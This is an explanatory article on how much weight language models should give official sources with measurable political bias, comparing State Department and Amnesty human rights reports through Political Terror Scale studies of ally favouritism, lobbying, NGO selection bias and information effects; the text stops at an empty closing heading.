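# How language models should weight official sources with measurable political bias

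## What are the human rights reports, and where do language models meet them?

The US State Department and the campaign group Amnesty International each publish a yearly report on human rights around the world, and their reports for 2024 contradict each other on El Salvador. The State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* says in its summary that there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses" in the country. Amnesty's *The State of the World's Human Rights; El Salvador 2024* lists arbitrary detentions, inhumane prison conditions and reports of torture.

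If someone asks a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) whether Salvadoran guards torture prisoners, the answer will be based on one of these accounts, on both, or on text by people who had read them. How much should the answer rely on each? The State Department has diplomats in the country, a legal duty to report and decades of practice, but it also works for a government with friends and enemies. The same question applies to any official source, meaning a document that a government or one of its agencies publishes. The human rights reports are unusually good for studying it because they come out every year, cover nearly every country, and describe many events that private organisations also write about.

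### The State Department's reports

The Secretary of State must report to Congress each year on human rights in every country that receives US aid and, since 1979, in all other members of the United Nations. Congress wanted this information so that it could stop sending aid to governments that abuse their own people. *Global Human Rights* (2025), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces the requirement to two sections of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. Congress added Section 502B in 1974 and strengthened it in 1976 to withhold security aid from any government with "a consistent pattern of gross violations" of human rights. Section 116, added in 1975, restricts development aid in a similar way.

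Accounts of when the reports began differ by a year or two. *What Are the U.S. Department of State Human Rights Reports?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the reporting requirement to 1977 and the first release, which covered 105 countries, to 1978. The edition for 2023 covered 194.

Each year the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor tells embassies what the reports should cover. Embassy officers write the first drafts, using what they hear from local officials, human rights defenders, NGOs and international bodies. Bureau staff in Washington then edit the drafts and settle the wording with the embassies and other offices in the department. The Department of Labor may contribute to the parts on workers' rights.

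Political interests can enter at any of these steps. The officers who write the first draft work in an embassy that has to get along with the government they are describing. The bureau in Washington is supposed to counter that pressure, and in 2018 the department's inspector general found its procedures for producing the reports "generally effective". But the Congressional Research Service also records that the reorganisation of 2025 closed most of the bureau's offices, including most of those whose officers followed particular countries. An administration can also use the guidance to drop whole topics, as it did for the reports on 2024. CSIS notes that foreign governments often hire lobbyists to soften their own entries.

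The reports are widely read. Members of Congress cite them in debates over aid, although the United States has seldom cut aid under either section of the Act. Diplomats raise them with foreign governments, and companies use them to judge the risk of an investment. In the United States, the reports "play a key role" in decisions on claims for protection from persecution or torture, according to *State Department Sabotages Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* (2025), a critique by the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies, a law-school centre in San Francisco. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political freedom, repeats the claim that the reports are the most downloaded items on the department's website.

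### Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch

Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch are private organisations that investigate abuses and campaign against them. No law requires them to report, and they choose where to investigate. According to CSIS, Amnesty has issued yearly reports since 1962 and has covered specific countries in them since 1971, which makes them older than the State Department's. Amnesty launched its latest edition, which assesses 144 countries, on April 21, 2026, according to a post on humanrightsdefenders.blog. Human Rights Watch published its first global report in 1989. Its press release *US* (2026) describes the current report as the 36th edition, with 529 pages on more than 100 countries.

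The State Department reports on dozens of countries that Amnesty International does not cover. Amnesty's *The State of the World's Human Rights* (2026) warns in its front matter that a country's absence does not imply an absence of violations, and that the length of an entry is no basis for comparing countries. The State Department publishes no report on the United States, though both NGOs cover it.

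American diplomats can reach state sources that NGO investigators often can't. NGOs don't need the goodwill of the government they are writing about in the way an embassy does, but they also campaign, which gives them reasons to stress the worst abuses.

The three publishers also draw on other groups' findings, including one another's. The State Department's report on Yemen for 2019 repeated findings from both Amnesty and Human Rights Watch, with attribution. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; El Salvador* (2026) cites local and international groups that had documented torture, disappearances and mass arbitrary detention. The same allegation in three reports may therefore come from three separate sources or from only one.

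### How a report becomes a number

The State Department does not rank countries. To compare its reports with anyone else's across thousands of cases, scholars first have to turn prose into scores. The measure that matters most here is the Political Terror Scale (PTS), which a team at the University of North Carolina, Asheville, maintains. It covers physical integrity rights, meaning freedom from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state. The team reads the three publishers' reports separately and gives each its own score: PTS-S for the State Department, PTS-A for Amnesty and PTS-H for Human Rights Watch. (A rival index, CIRI, merges sources instead.)

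The scale has five levels, adapted from a 1980 Freedom House yearbook. Haschke (2025), in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook*, defines them roughly as follows.

| Score | What the report describes |
|---|---|
| 1 | A secure rule of law. Nobody goes to prison for their views, torture is rare, and political murder is extremely rare. |
| 2 | Some imprisonment for peaceful political activity, affecting few people. Torture and beatings are exceptional. |
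| 3 | Extensive political imprisonment, now or recently. Political murder and brutality may be common, and the state may hold people without limit for their views. |
| 4 | Murder, disappearance and torture are a common part of life, but mostly hit people who take an interest in politics or ideas. |
| 5 | The terror of level 4 reaches the whole population, and leaders set no limits on their methods. |

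Before scoring, a coder decides which allegations count. The abuse must violate physical integrity and must have happened in the year of the report, inside the country's territory, at the hands of the state or someone acting for it. These rules exclude many allegations. Russia's 2019 score leaves out the killing of a Chechen exile in Berlin because it happened abroad, and Saudi Arabia's leaves out 177 executions because the scale doesn't cover capital punishment. Hunger among prisoners in Madagascar doesn't count because the State Department did not describe a decision to starve them, but it does count when guards in Brazil withheld medical care.

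Coders then judge what is left on three dimensions. Scope is the type of abuse, and a killing weighs more than a beating. Intensity is how often abuse happens. Range is how much of the population is exposed, and indiscriminate violence scores worse than violence against a targeted group. Reports seldom give exact counts, so coders judge intensity by the wording, from "isolated" through "some" and "routinely" to "systematic". An editor in Washington could therefore improve a country's score by changing "widespread" to "some reports of", even if the underlying facts were the same.

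At least two coders read each report, and they must set aside anything they know about the country from elsewhere. Their scores match in about 80% of cases. When they differ, they discuss the report, and a third coder breaks the tie if they still disagree. A coder torn between two scores must give the lower one, which is more favorable to the country. A thin or evasive report therefore tends to lower the score, because it leaves more room for doubt. Since coders reading the same report differ about a fifth of the time, a one-point gap between PTS-S and PTS-A for a single country-year (one country in one year) is weak evidence of anything. It takes a pattern over many country-years to show a lean.

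A Political Terror Scale score describes a report, not the actual conditions. In *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines*, the scale's team calls the opposite reading one of the most common misconceptions about its work. A score of 5 means that somebody wrote a devastating report, and a score of 1 means that somebody reported little or nothing.

Between 2023 and 2024, the score for Israel within its pre-1967 borders went from 3 to 4 based on Amnesty's reports and from 4 to 3 based on the State Department's. It stayed at 4 based on Human Rights Watch's. Conditions in Israel can't have become both better and worse in the same year, so at least part of that movement comes from the report writers or the coders. Based on Amnesty's report on 2024, coders gave Ukraine a 1, the score for a secure rule of law, even though it was being invaded. Under the coding rules, what Russian forces do in Ukraine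 does not count towards Ukraine's score, and coders can use only what Amnesty wrote. Anyone who quotes that 1 as a fact about life in Ukraine has misread the scale, and a language model that takes the number from a table could easily make the same mistake.

### Authority, reliability and bias

People who call a source "good" may mean different things. One is authority, or how far people defer to a source because of who published it. An asylum judge turns to the State Department's report because the system directs judges there, and would do so even in a year when the embassy had done sloppy work.

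Reliability is how often a source gets things right. If an embassy officer copies down prison headcounts carelessly, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the report becomes less reliable, but nobody gains from the mistakes.

Political bias is a systematic lean that follows the author's interests. In *State Department reports downplay the dangers in countries that asylum seekers are fleeing* (2026), the Associated Press found an example outside the annual reports, in background papers that the State Department prepared for immigration courts. The department describes Gracias a Dios, a region of Honduras, differently depending on what the government wants from the reader. It warns American travellers to stay away because of murder, armed robbery and terrorist groups, but its paper for judges who decide whether Hondurans may stay in the United States calls the region "low-crime" and "functioning".

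Random error and bias need different remedies. Averaging over many reports reduces random error but not bias, so the average of forty years of flattering reports on an ally would be precise but still too favorable. A reader who knows the size and direction of a bias can correct for it, as someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos light can add two kilos. A source's authority is a poor guide to either problem. The State Department's reports had been improving for years before observers came to treat them as authoritative, and there is no reason to expect that reputation to change faster if the reports get worse.

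A source can also be trustworthy on one country and not on another. Elliott Abrams, who ran the State Department's human rights work from 1982 to 1985, reviewed the reports covering 2024 in *The New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that attacking enemies is easy and that the real test is how the department treats friendly dictatorships. By that test he found the reports "generally honest", since the entries on Saudi Arabia and Egypt list torture and arbitrary detention. He called the El Salvador entry "a whitewash"; the country's president is a close ally of the Trump administration.

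The department's own archive supports him on El Salvador. The summary of the U.S. State Department's *2023 Country Report on Human Rights Practices* lists credible reports of unlawful killings, enforced disappearance and torture. A year later the department wrote that the situation had not changed significantly and that there were no credible reports of significant abuses. If the 2023 summary was true, it is hard to see how both statements could be. A single grade for the State Department would hide this inconsistency, whether a person or a model applied it.

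### Pretraining and retrieval

A language model can meet one of these reports at two points in its life, and they call for separate treatment.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The developer collects a huge body of text, much of it from the public web, and has the model predict each word from the words before it. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers so that the right words become more likely. The human rights reports are free and in English, and they go back decades, so such a collection very probably contains them. It will also contain news stories, court decisions and NGO papers that quote them, often without naming the original source.

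Retrieval happens much later, when somebody asks a question. Software searches the web or a document store, ranks the results and adds a few passages to the model's input, usually with a title or address attached. The model then writes its answer using that input.

Source weight is how far a source's statement moves a belief or an answer. In an invented retrieval example, a model might estimate an 80% chance that torture is common in Salvadoran prisons, then lower that to 50% after reading the State Department's summary. If the same words under an unknown blogger's name lowered the estimate only to 70%, then 20 of the 30 points came from the State Department's name. The ranking software applies its own weight first, because a report that never reaches the model has no effect.

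In pretraining, a source's weight is closer to how often the model sees it than to a decision about how far to trust it. A passage that appears a hundred times in the training data influences the model far more often than one that appears once. Developers affect this when they filter out some sites, delete duplicates or repeat text they think is good, but they rarely decide how far to trust a particular ministry. A model that has seen many State Department reports will be good at predicting what the State Department writes, but only experiments can show whether it also repeats those claims as fact without attribution. A direct experiment would mean training two models, one with the reports and one without, which costs vastly more than swapping a name at the top of a passage.

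The remedies also differ. A developer can instruct a model to look for a second source whenever it retrieves a government report about one of that government's allies. This works because the model can see who published the report. The instruction helps much less with claims the model absorbed in pretraining, because the text it learned them from may not have named the original source.

Retrieval also loses context, because it usually delivers passages rather than whole books. A model that retrieves the page on El Salvador will seldom get Amnesty's warning, at the front of the volume, about missing countries and short entries. Retrieved text can conflict with what a model learned in training. A model whose training text ends before August 2025, when the reports on 2024 came out, may have learned the department's earlier account of Salvadoran killings and torture. If it searches today, it may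 retrieve the newer summary, in which the same department states that there were no credible reports of significant abuses.

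## How far does the State Department differ from Amnesty International, and in whose favour?

El Salvador is one country, and its entry could have changed for many reasons. To find out whether the State Department is biased in general, researchers need to compare thousands of its reports with those of a second publisher. They usually choose Amnesty International, because coders have scored both sets of reports going back to 1976.

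Amnesty published no report on 2013, and users of the Political Terror Scale kept asking whether they could use State Department scores instead. The scale's *Missingness and Comparability of Scores* compares the State Department scores (PTS-S) with the Amnesty scores (PTS-A) for the 4,853 country-years from 1976 to 2012 that have both. The two scores match in 58% of country-years, differ by one level in about 39%, and differ by more than one level in about 3%. Amnesty's score is the worse of the two in about 25% of all country-years, and the State Department's is worse in 17%.

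Some of that disagreement comes from the coders, who sometimes code the same report differently. If coding noise explained all of it, each publisher would be the harsher one equally often, in about 21% of country-years. The actual split of 25% to 17% suggests a lean, though a small one across all countries and years together.

The lean was much stronger early on. From 1976 to about 1990, the State Department's average score was consistently more favourable than Amnesty's. The averages then converged, and in the last years of the data the State Department was slightly harsher. Agreement was lowest in 1978, when the scores matched in only 25% of cases.

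The early reports look so biased partly because of which countries they covered. Before 1980 the State Department reported only on countries that received American aid or might receive it. A scholar who pools those years with later ones will therefore attribute to greater honesty some of the change that came from covering more countries.

The two publishers' averages have converged, but since 1990 their individual scores have still differed in around 40% of country-years. These differences mostly cancel out, though not for every country. In tests of each country with at least five pairs of scores, the State Department was reliably harsher on Russia, Belarus, Georgia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Mozambique, Angola and Nicaragua. Amnesty was reliably harsher on West Germany, Colombia, Saudi Arabia and Israel.

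At the threshold the team used, about one country in ten would look biased by chance alone, so a single country's presence on the list is weak evidence of bias. But chance would not explain a pattern that matches how well countries got on with Washington. The gap for Belarus, Georgia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan also can't be left over from the Cold War reports, because those countries became independent only in 1991.

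A gap between two publishers doesn't show which one is wrong. Amnesty may have been too hard on Israel, or too easy on Belarus. But researchers can check whether the gap follows American interests, which Amnesty has no obvious reason to track.

### Allies before and after 1989

In 2001 the political scientists Steven Poe, Sabine Carey and Tanya Vazquez published *How Are These Pictures Different?*, which set the pattern for later work. They subtracted one score from the other for each country-year from 1976 to 1995 and looked for country characteristics that predicted the difference. The scores matched in 54.7% of cases, and on average the State Department's were about a fifth of a level more favourable. The department went easier on US allies and trading partners and harder on rivals.

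A weakness of this kind of correlation is that allies differ from other countries in many ways. If Amnesty's researchers found it easier to work in Turkey than in Vietnam, for example, they would collect more allegations in Turkey. The State Department would then look lenient toward Turkey by comparison, even if it had reported everything it knew.

Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009), in *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting*, used the end of the Cold War to address this problem. They compared the gap between State Department and Amnesty reports for U.S. Cold War allies with the gap for other countries, before and after the Cold War ended. A lasting difference between the two groups, such as Amnesty's access, would appear in both periods and cancel out. They found that siding with the United States during the Cold War significantly improved a country's State Department report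 relative to Amnesty's.

They classed countries as allies by their votes in the UN General Assembly on questions that divided the United States and the Soviet Union. The more often a country voted with the United States, the more favourably the State Department reported on it compared with Amnesty International. This favouritism faded after the Cold War ended.

A year later, the same economists plotted the average scores in *Watchdog or Lapdog?* (Qian and Yanagizawa 2010). In their graphs, the State Department gives allies better scores than other countries throughout the Cold War, and the difference disappears almost immediately afterwards. Amnesty's scores for the two groups are similar in both periods. So the State Department, not Amnesty, changed how it treated allies, which is probably the best evidence that the Cold War bias towards allies came from the department.

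The department stayed harsher than Amnesty on Belarus and Azerbaijan, which is compatible with Qian and Yanagizawa's finding that the favoritism vanished. They left the former Soviet republics out of their sample because many of them had no UN seat before 1991, so their result is only about how the department treated its friends among developing countries.

Other political scientists have since extended the Poe team's comparison to more years, with similar results. Scores matched in 54.3% of cases, no pair differed by more than three levels, and countries of strategic interest to the United States still tended to get kinder State Department reports. The researchers also considered whether a country that trades a lot with the United States might actually treat its people better and so deserve a good report. But a real improvement should also show up in Amnesty's report, so it would not widen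 the gap.

### What happens when an ally joins the Security Council

The end of the Cold War changed many things at once, so for their 2010 paper Qian and Yanagizawa looked for an event that changed little besides a country's value to the United States. They chose membership of the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen seats rotate among countries for two-year terms. A friendly government is more useful to the United States while it can vote on sanctions and the use of force, and a mild human rights report is an easy favor to offer in return. If the State Department does such favors, its reports on allies should become milder when those countries join the Council and harsher again when they leave.

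In simplified form, the economists estimated this equation for each country and year:

gap = θ × (alliance × Council seat) + country effect + year effect + controls + error

The gap is PTS-S minus PTS-A, so a negative number means the State Department rated the country more favourably than Amnesty did. The country effect controls for everything about a country that stays the same, and the year effect controls for everything that changes for all countries together. θ (theta) then measures whether a Council seat changes the gap more for countries that vote with the United States more often.

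The full sample had 104 developing countries, and the main estimates cover 1976 to 1988. The estimate of θ was −3.56, which is the effect for a country that always voted with the United States. No country did so. Turkey came closest, voting with the United States on 40% of the divided votes, while the median country did so on 7%. For that median country the effect is 0.07 × 3.56, or about a quarter of a level. Since scores come only in whole levels, this can be pictured as one report in four improving by one level.

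The timing fits the theory well. The effect appears during a country's two years on the Council, but not in the two years before or after. It is also absent after the Cold War, when these countries' votes mattered less. Zaire, whose dictator Mobutu was a favorite of the Reagan administration, is a large outlier, but excluding it leaves the estimate about the same size, though less precise.

Parts of the economists' analysis are weaker. They held Amnesty's score constant even though it is already part of the gap, and they conceded that this would cause problems if the scores contained measurement error. They saw no reason to suspect such error, but a fifth of first readings in the coding process disagree, which seems like a reason. They also reported that 84% of scores were identical, against 54% to 58% in the other comparisons, and the samples do not look different enough to explain that.

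In the 2013 revision of *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media*, Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2010) again found that the gap changed when allies joined the Council. However, neither publisher's score changed significantly on its own, whereas the State Department's had in the first version. The two publishers' scores still diverge when the theory predicts, but it is less clear which publisher's score changed.

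### The same test on American newspapers

Qian and Yanagizawa's larger question was whether the government could also influence the press. For the 2010 paper, they searched six national newspapers for articles containing a country's name, the phrase "human rights" and a word such as "torture" or "disappearances". They estimated that a Council seat during the Cold War cut coverage of abuses by 29.5% for Brazil, 57.4% for Honduras, 66% for Zaire and 82% for Chile.

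The American government could influence these newspapers even though it didn't own them. In the 1980s the State Department housed an Office of Public Diplomacy, whose staff complained to editors about unwelcome stories and offered private briefings to reporters they liked. In 1982, officials at the US embassy in El Salvador boasted that they had forced out Raymond Bonner, a *New York Times* correspondent whose reporting displeased them.

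The country figures need some care because a Council seat also makes a country more newsworthy. The 2013 revision estimates both effects using five newspapers and 91 countries. A seat by itself raises coverage of a country's abuses, and closeness to the United States lowers it. The two effects cancel out for a country that votes with the United States on about 8.5% of divided votes, and 39% of the countries voted with it more often than that.

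By this arithmetic, a country at 7%, the median in the earlier paper, would have had slightly more coverage after joining. The 2010 paper reported a 48% fall for such a country because its calculation included only the second force. If the figures for Brazil and Chile come from the same calculation, they also overstate the net fall.

In the revised paper's main result, a Council seat brought about 34% less coverage for a fairly close ally, such as Egypt or Ecuador, than for a more distant country, such as Mali (42% when measured as a difference in logarithms). That came to roughly eight fewer stories. The version of *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media* published in 2017 covers 1946 to 2010 and shows the same pattern, with a Council seat followed by more coverage for countries that were not allies and less for strong allies.

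Readers might have wanted less news about friendly governments, which would produce the same numbers without any pressure from officials. The economists checked whether the effect was larger in newspapers with more conservative readers and found no sign that it was. The effect was larger in newspapers with more Pulitzer Prizes for foreign reporting, which they take to mean that officials tried hardest to influence the papers people trusted. Both findings are weak evidence because they come from only five newspapers.

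Even so, the newspaper result matters when a reader or a language model checks the State Department against the American press of the 1980s. If both said little about an ally's prisons, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same officials may have influenced both.

### Governments that hire lobbyists

A foreign government can also pay lobbyists to help with its image. American law requires lobbyists who work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and disclose their contracts. Political scientists matched these filings with the Political Terror Scale for 1976 to 2012. All but nine of the 132 countries in their main analysis hired a lobbying firm at some point.

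The researchers found that a government that lobbied more in one year was more likely to get a better score from the State Department than from Amnesty in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of contracts raised the predicted probability by almost 25%, and a similar increase in spending raised it by about 15%. The State Department's score itself also improved, by about 5%.

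In Chad, for example, the government paid Hayward International $95,976 for public relations in 1995. The firm helped with the president's visit to the UN's fiftieth anniversary and set up meetings with American officials, journalists and human rights organisations. Chad's PTS-S score had been 4 for years but fell to 2 for 1996, while its PTS-A score stayed at 4. The State Department wrote that human rights groups had reported "only scattered abuses" by the army, and it praised a minister's reforms. Amnesty described torture as widespread and wrote that scores of people had been executed without trial.

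A gap of two levels is hard to attribute to the coders. But Chad also adopted constitutional reforms in 1996, and no document shows that the meetings changed the text. The same doubt applies to the statistics. A government that is really reforming may hire lobbyists to advertise its progress just as American diplomats are noticing the improvement for themselves, and Amnesty might be slower to give credit. The researchers found that a country's Amnesty score did not predict whether it hired lobbyists the following year, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

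### Do allies get kinder reports or not?

In the lobbying data, a formal alliance with the United States had no significant effect on whether the State Department scored a country more favourably than Amnesty did, once the researchers accounted for lobbying, aid, wealth, democracy and the Cold War. This seems to contradict the findings of the Poe team and both of the economists' papers.

The method may explain much of this. The lobbying analysis includes country fixed effects, like the equation above, so it compares each country only with itself at other times. Turkey was in NATO for the whole period and has no years without an alliance to compare, so it can't influence the alliance estimate, however kindly the State Department treated it. The estimate depends entirely on countries that entered or left an alliance between 1976 and 2012. Many of these were Eastern European countries that joined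 NATO from 1999 onwards, when the favoritism that the economists measured had already faded.

The estimate is also very imprecise. The published numbers are compatible with an alliance cutting the odds of a kinder score by more than half or nearly quadrupling them. That range isn't evidence of no effect. However, the researchers report that their first model gave identical results with other methods, including one that does use differences between countries. They were interested in lobbying, though, and it isn't clear that the check covered the alliance estimate.

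The studies also define allies differently. The lobbying researchers used treaties, and the economists used UN votes. A treaty-based measure will misclassify some of the countries where the State Department's lean is easiest to see. Israel and Saudi Arabia, the obvious examples of American friends that Amnesty judges more harshly, had no mutual defence treaty with the United States. Nicaragua had one throughout the 1980s, under the Rio Treaty of 1947, while Washington was arming rebels to overthrow its government.

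When the lobbying researchers analysed the State Department's score itself and held Amnesty's constant, an alliance was associated with a score about a third of a level worse. This estimate was significant, and it was the only result in that analysis that went against their predictions. It also reflects only countries whose alliances changed, but other evidence points the same way.

*The Politics of Scrutiny in Human Rights Monitoring* (Bagozzi and Berliner, 2018) analyses the wording of State Department reports rather than scores. Bagozzi and Berliner ran nearly 6,300 reports, covering 1977 to 2012, through a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "killed", "disappeared" and "security forces", and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. They then tested whether the mix of topics varied with a country's relations with the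 United States and with politics in Washington. Reports on US allies gave more attention to violations of physical integrity rights, the gravest abuses in the reports. The president's party made no systematic difference.

Bagozzi and Berliner found that the department devotes a larger share of its text to killings and torture when it reports on allies, so it can't usually be hiding their crimes by leaving them out. But the share of text doesn't measure how severely the department judges a country. The department can spend several pages on torture and still describe it as scattered and declining, as it did with Chad. A coder would give that report a mild score, even though a topic model would detect a great deal of text about torture.

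Both could plausibly happen in the same report. The reports are meant to guide decisions on aid, so members of Congress have the most reason to ask about governments that get American money and weapons. An embassy in such a country has to cover the prisons at length because someone in Washington will check, but it can still describe them in milder words. No one has tested this explanation by measuring topic and tone in the same reports, so it remains a guess, though both sets of findings are consistent with it.

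The result on the president's party shows only that Republican and Democratic administrations gave similar amounts of space to each topic up to 2012. They could still have differed in how harshly they wrote, and later administrations could have behaved differently.

### How large is the bias?

On a five-level scale, the State Department rates countries slightly more favourably than Amnesty does on average, by about 0.2 of a level in the Poe team's data and 0.14 in Qian and Yanagizawa's. The Council effect for a median country adds about a quarter of a level for two years. When the two publishers disagree, they nearly always differ by a single level. That is still enough to matter to someone whose case depends on it, because the step from 2 to 3, for example, separates a country that imprisons a few people for their politics from one that does so extensively.

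The bias is uneven across countries, which the averages don't show. Most countries show no consistent bias in either direction. It is concentrated in countries that the US government had a reason to protect or condemn, and the bias in favour of friendly countries was largest before 1990. Applying the same correction to every country would therefore do more harm than good. Making every State Department score one level worse would reduce the share of country-years in which it matches Amnesty's from 58% to at most 25%.

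## Can the NGO reports serve as the standard of truth?

Moving the State Department's scores closer to Amnesty's makes them more accurate only if Amnesty's scores are accurate, and none of the comparisons so far shows that they are. A critic of Amnesty could read the same numbers as a measure of Amnesty's bias against American allies.

Qian and Yanagizawa anticipated this objection and wrote that they "need not assume that Amnesty reports the truth". They assumed instead that American strategic interests cause the differences between the two sets of scores, and that the State Department's reports do not drive Amnesty's.

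A little algebra shows why Amnesty's accuracy matters less than one might expect. Let T be the true level of abuse in a country. The State Department's score is T + s and Amnesty's is T + a, where s and a are the two publishers' errors. Then:

gap = (T + s) − (T + a) = s − a

The true score cancels out when one report's score is subtracted from the other's, so the economists don't need to know it. If Amnesty is always half a level too harsh, its error, a, is 0.5 every year and can't explain why the gap changes when an ally joins the Security Council. But if Amnesty becomes harsher on American allies at just that moment, the economists will wrongly attribute the change to the State Department. They need Amnesty's errors to be unrelated to the event they are studying, which is a much easier condition to meet than accuracy.

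Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott could partly check this. In their 2013 revision, Amnesty's scores did not change when an ally held a Council seat, which is reassuring but not proof.

It is harder to know whether Amnesty reacted to the State Department. For some years, major human rights groups published annual critiques of the department's reports. If Amnesty had written more severely about US allies because it thought the department was whitewashing them, it should have eased off when the whitewashing faded after the Cold War. Its scores for allies and other countries stayed similar in both periods, so there is little sign of such a reaction.

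The method can show that the State Department's treatment of allies changed, but not how far its reports were from the truth. Anyone who says the department was a fifth of a level too lenient is assuming that Amnesty's errors average out to zero.

### Which countries get attention

An NGO can be biased in which countries it chooses to cover or in how harshly it describes them. Critics often fail to distinguish the two, but the evidence for bias in the choice of countries is much stronger.

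Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, coded 10,075 background reports and 3,208 press releases that Amnesty published from 1986 to 2000. Amnesty wrote the most background reports about Turkey and the most press releases about the United States. It issued 103 press releases on the United Kingdom and 64 on Rwanda, where a genocide took place during that period. North Korea, Somalia and Burundi were some of the most repressive countries by Amnesty's own accounts, but none of them were among the countries it wrote about most.

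The researchers then estimated how each of several factors affected Amnesty's yearly output on 148 countries, holding the other factors and the previous year's output constant. The table shows some of their coefficients converted to percentages.

| Change in a country | Background reports | Press releases |
|---|---|---|
| One level worse on the Amnesty-based terror score | 25% more | 80% more |
| One more story on its abuses in both the *Economist* and *Newsweek* | no clear effect | 24% more |
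| An economy twice as large | no clear effect | 9% more |
| US military aid of $100 million instead of $1 million | 19% more | no clear effect |

Amnesty did write more about countries with worse abuses. But the figure for military aid gives some support to a complaint made in the 1980s by Elliott Abrams and other American conservatives that human rights groups focused unduly on US allies. That figure is also the least reliable in the table. It barely passes a loose test of significance, and Ron and colleagues warn that other statistical techniques give different results.

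Amnesty's staff gave their reasons in interviews. They said that powerful countries set an example for others, and that criticising the West helped answer charges of bias against poorer countries. Some said that work on prominent countries brought in donations. Monthly data showed that Amnesty's press releases and news coverage influenced each other. One employee complained that Amnesty's work on Afghanistan had shrunk when Western journalists left.

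Adding Human Rights Watch does not solve the problem. Eight of the ten countries it reported on most from 1991 to 2000 were also on Amnesty's lists. *When do opportunities become trade-offs for social movement organizations* (Rodgers, 2009) found that both organisations had adapted their structures and campaigns to the tastes and routines of the global media. If both publish a lot about Israel and little about Burundi, Human Rights Watch's choice adds little evidence about which country is worse.

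*Selective attention?* (2025), by Arman Azedi of American University, found a similar pattern in over 3,700 cases from 1995 to 2018 in which international news covered a human rights group's criticism of a state. Groups tended to focus on the states that tortured and killed civilians most severely, but countries with anti-government protests also drew more criticism. Amnesty reported on societies with few phones and little internet access, which smaller groups tended to neglect. The data leave out criticism that no journalist covered, so they partly measure what journalists found interesting.

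### Does Amnesty exaggerate?

Bias in which countries Amnesty writes about doesn't necessarily distort the Political Terror Scale much, because coders score each country's entry in Amnesty's annual report, not the press releases about it. So the finding that Amnesty wrote a lot about Israel doesn't show that Israel's score was too harsh.

There is still reason to suspect that NGOs exaggerate. The Political Terror Scale team cites an argument that Amnesty would struggle to mobilise members and attract donations if human rights improved enough around the world. Amnesty therefore has an incentive to keep reporting bad news, by raising its standards or turning to abuses it used to ignore. But it also has an incentive not to get caught exaggerating, because governments and journalists listen to it only while they think it is careful.

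In *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives*, Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013) tried to find out which incentive is stronger. They expected Amnesty to be most likely to exaggerate when a country was in the news, because reporters would press Amnesty to comment even if its information was poor. They expected less exaggeration where many local human rights groups could supply good information, and where a leader needed the support of a larger share of the people with a say in choosing the government.

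Nobody can observe exaggeration directly, so the researchers treated it as a hidden variable in a zero-inflated ordered probit. An ordered probit is a regression for outcomes with ranked levels, such as mild, serious and severe. The zero-inflated version assumes that some cases in the same category got there by different routes, and estimates how likely each route is from the characteristics of the case. The researchers used it to estimate the probability that Amnesty was exaggerating and to correct for the resulting bias. They also allowed the unmeasured causes of exaggeration to be related to those of severe allegations.

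The results supported their expectations, and they concluded that Amnesty rarely gives in to the temptation to exaggerate. This is the most direct evidence available on the question, but it depends on a model that looks for patterns across countries, which would miss exaggeration that was about equal everywhere.

Other advocates have been less careful. *Dueling incentives*, an article on sexual violence in Liberia's civil war, shows that two frequently cited claims about rape there were inaccurate. It attributes such errors to a conflict between advocates' short-term need for drama and their long-term need for credibility.

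NGO reports can also be too mild. *The Politics of Naming and Shaming*, an Emory University dissertation covering nearly 40,000 reports by over 90 groups, found that groups that deal directly with governments tend to focus on the worst abusers but are less likely to criticise them harshly. Embassies also deal directly with governments, so they face much the same trade-off.

### The information effect

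Even a scrupulous NGO's reports can make a country appear to get worse when its government is behaving no worse than before, because monitors are finding out more. *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (Clark and Sikkink, 2010) examines this information effect in Latin America, where the number of domestic human rights organisations grew from 220 to 550 between 1981 and 1990.

Their main example is Brazil, which had a military government until 1985. A Brazilian government commission found that the state rarely killed political opponents or made them disappear after 1979, and had not done so at all since 1985. Yet Brazil's average score on the Political Terror Scale worsened from 3 in the 1970s and 1980s to about 4 in the two democratic decades that followed.

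Amnesty's reporting changed in the meantime. Its 1976 report on Brazil described 800 political prisoners, 23 disappeared people and systematic torture, and coders gave it a 3. By 1987 Amnesty was also investigating the torture of ordinary criminal suspects, and murders by landowners' hired gunmen whom the authorities had failed to pursue. Clark and Sikkink think, but can't prove, that the police may well have been just as violent under the generals, when few people were documenting it. The State Department wrote in its report on 1987 that such violence was apparently increasing, so some of the deterioration may have been real.

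They also tested whether longer reports get worse scores. Using the State Department's score as a rough control for actual abuse, they found that every extra 100 words in an Amnesty entry worsened its score by about 0.03 of a level. The entries varied a lot in length, and one that was a standard deviation longer (about 700 words) would score roughly 0.2 of a level worse, which is about the average gap between Amnesty's and the State Department's scores.

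This result needs caution. Amnesty might write a longer entry because it has found abuses that the State Department left out, in which case the worse score is correct. The draft also contradicts itself on whether a higher number on its rescaled measure means better or worse, although it consistently interprets the result as longer reports getting worse scores. If that interpretation is right, bias in selection can affect severity scores after all, because the countries that interest Amnesty may get longer entries.

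Conversely, a country can look better in the reports because its government has killed or frightened off the people who would report abuses. In Guatemala, the army's campaign against the Mayan population in the early 1980s left no effective local human rights groups until the middle of the decade. Researchers have built statistical models to separate changes in monitoring from changes in abuse, but a reader can't separate them by comparing two reports.

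### What a physical check looks like

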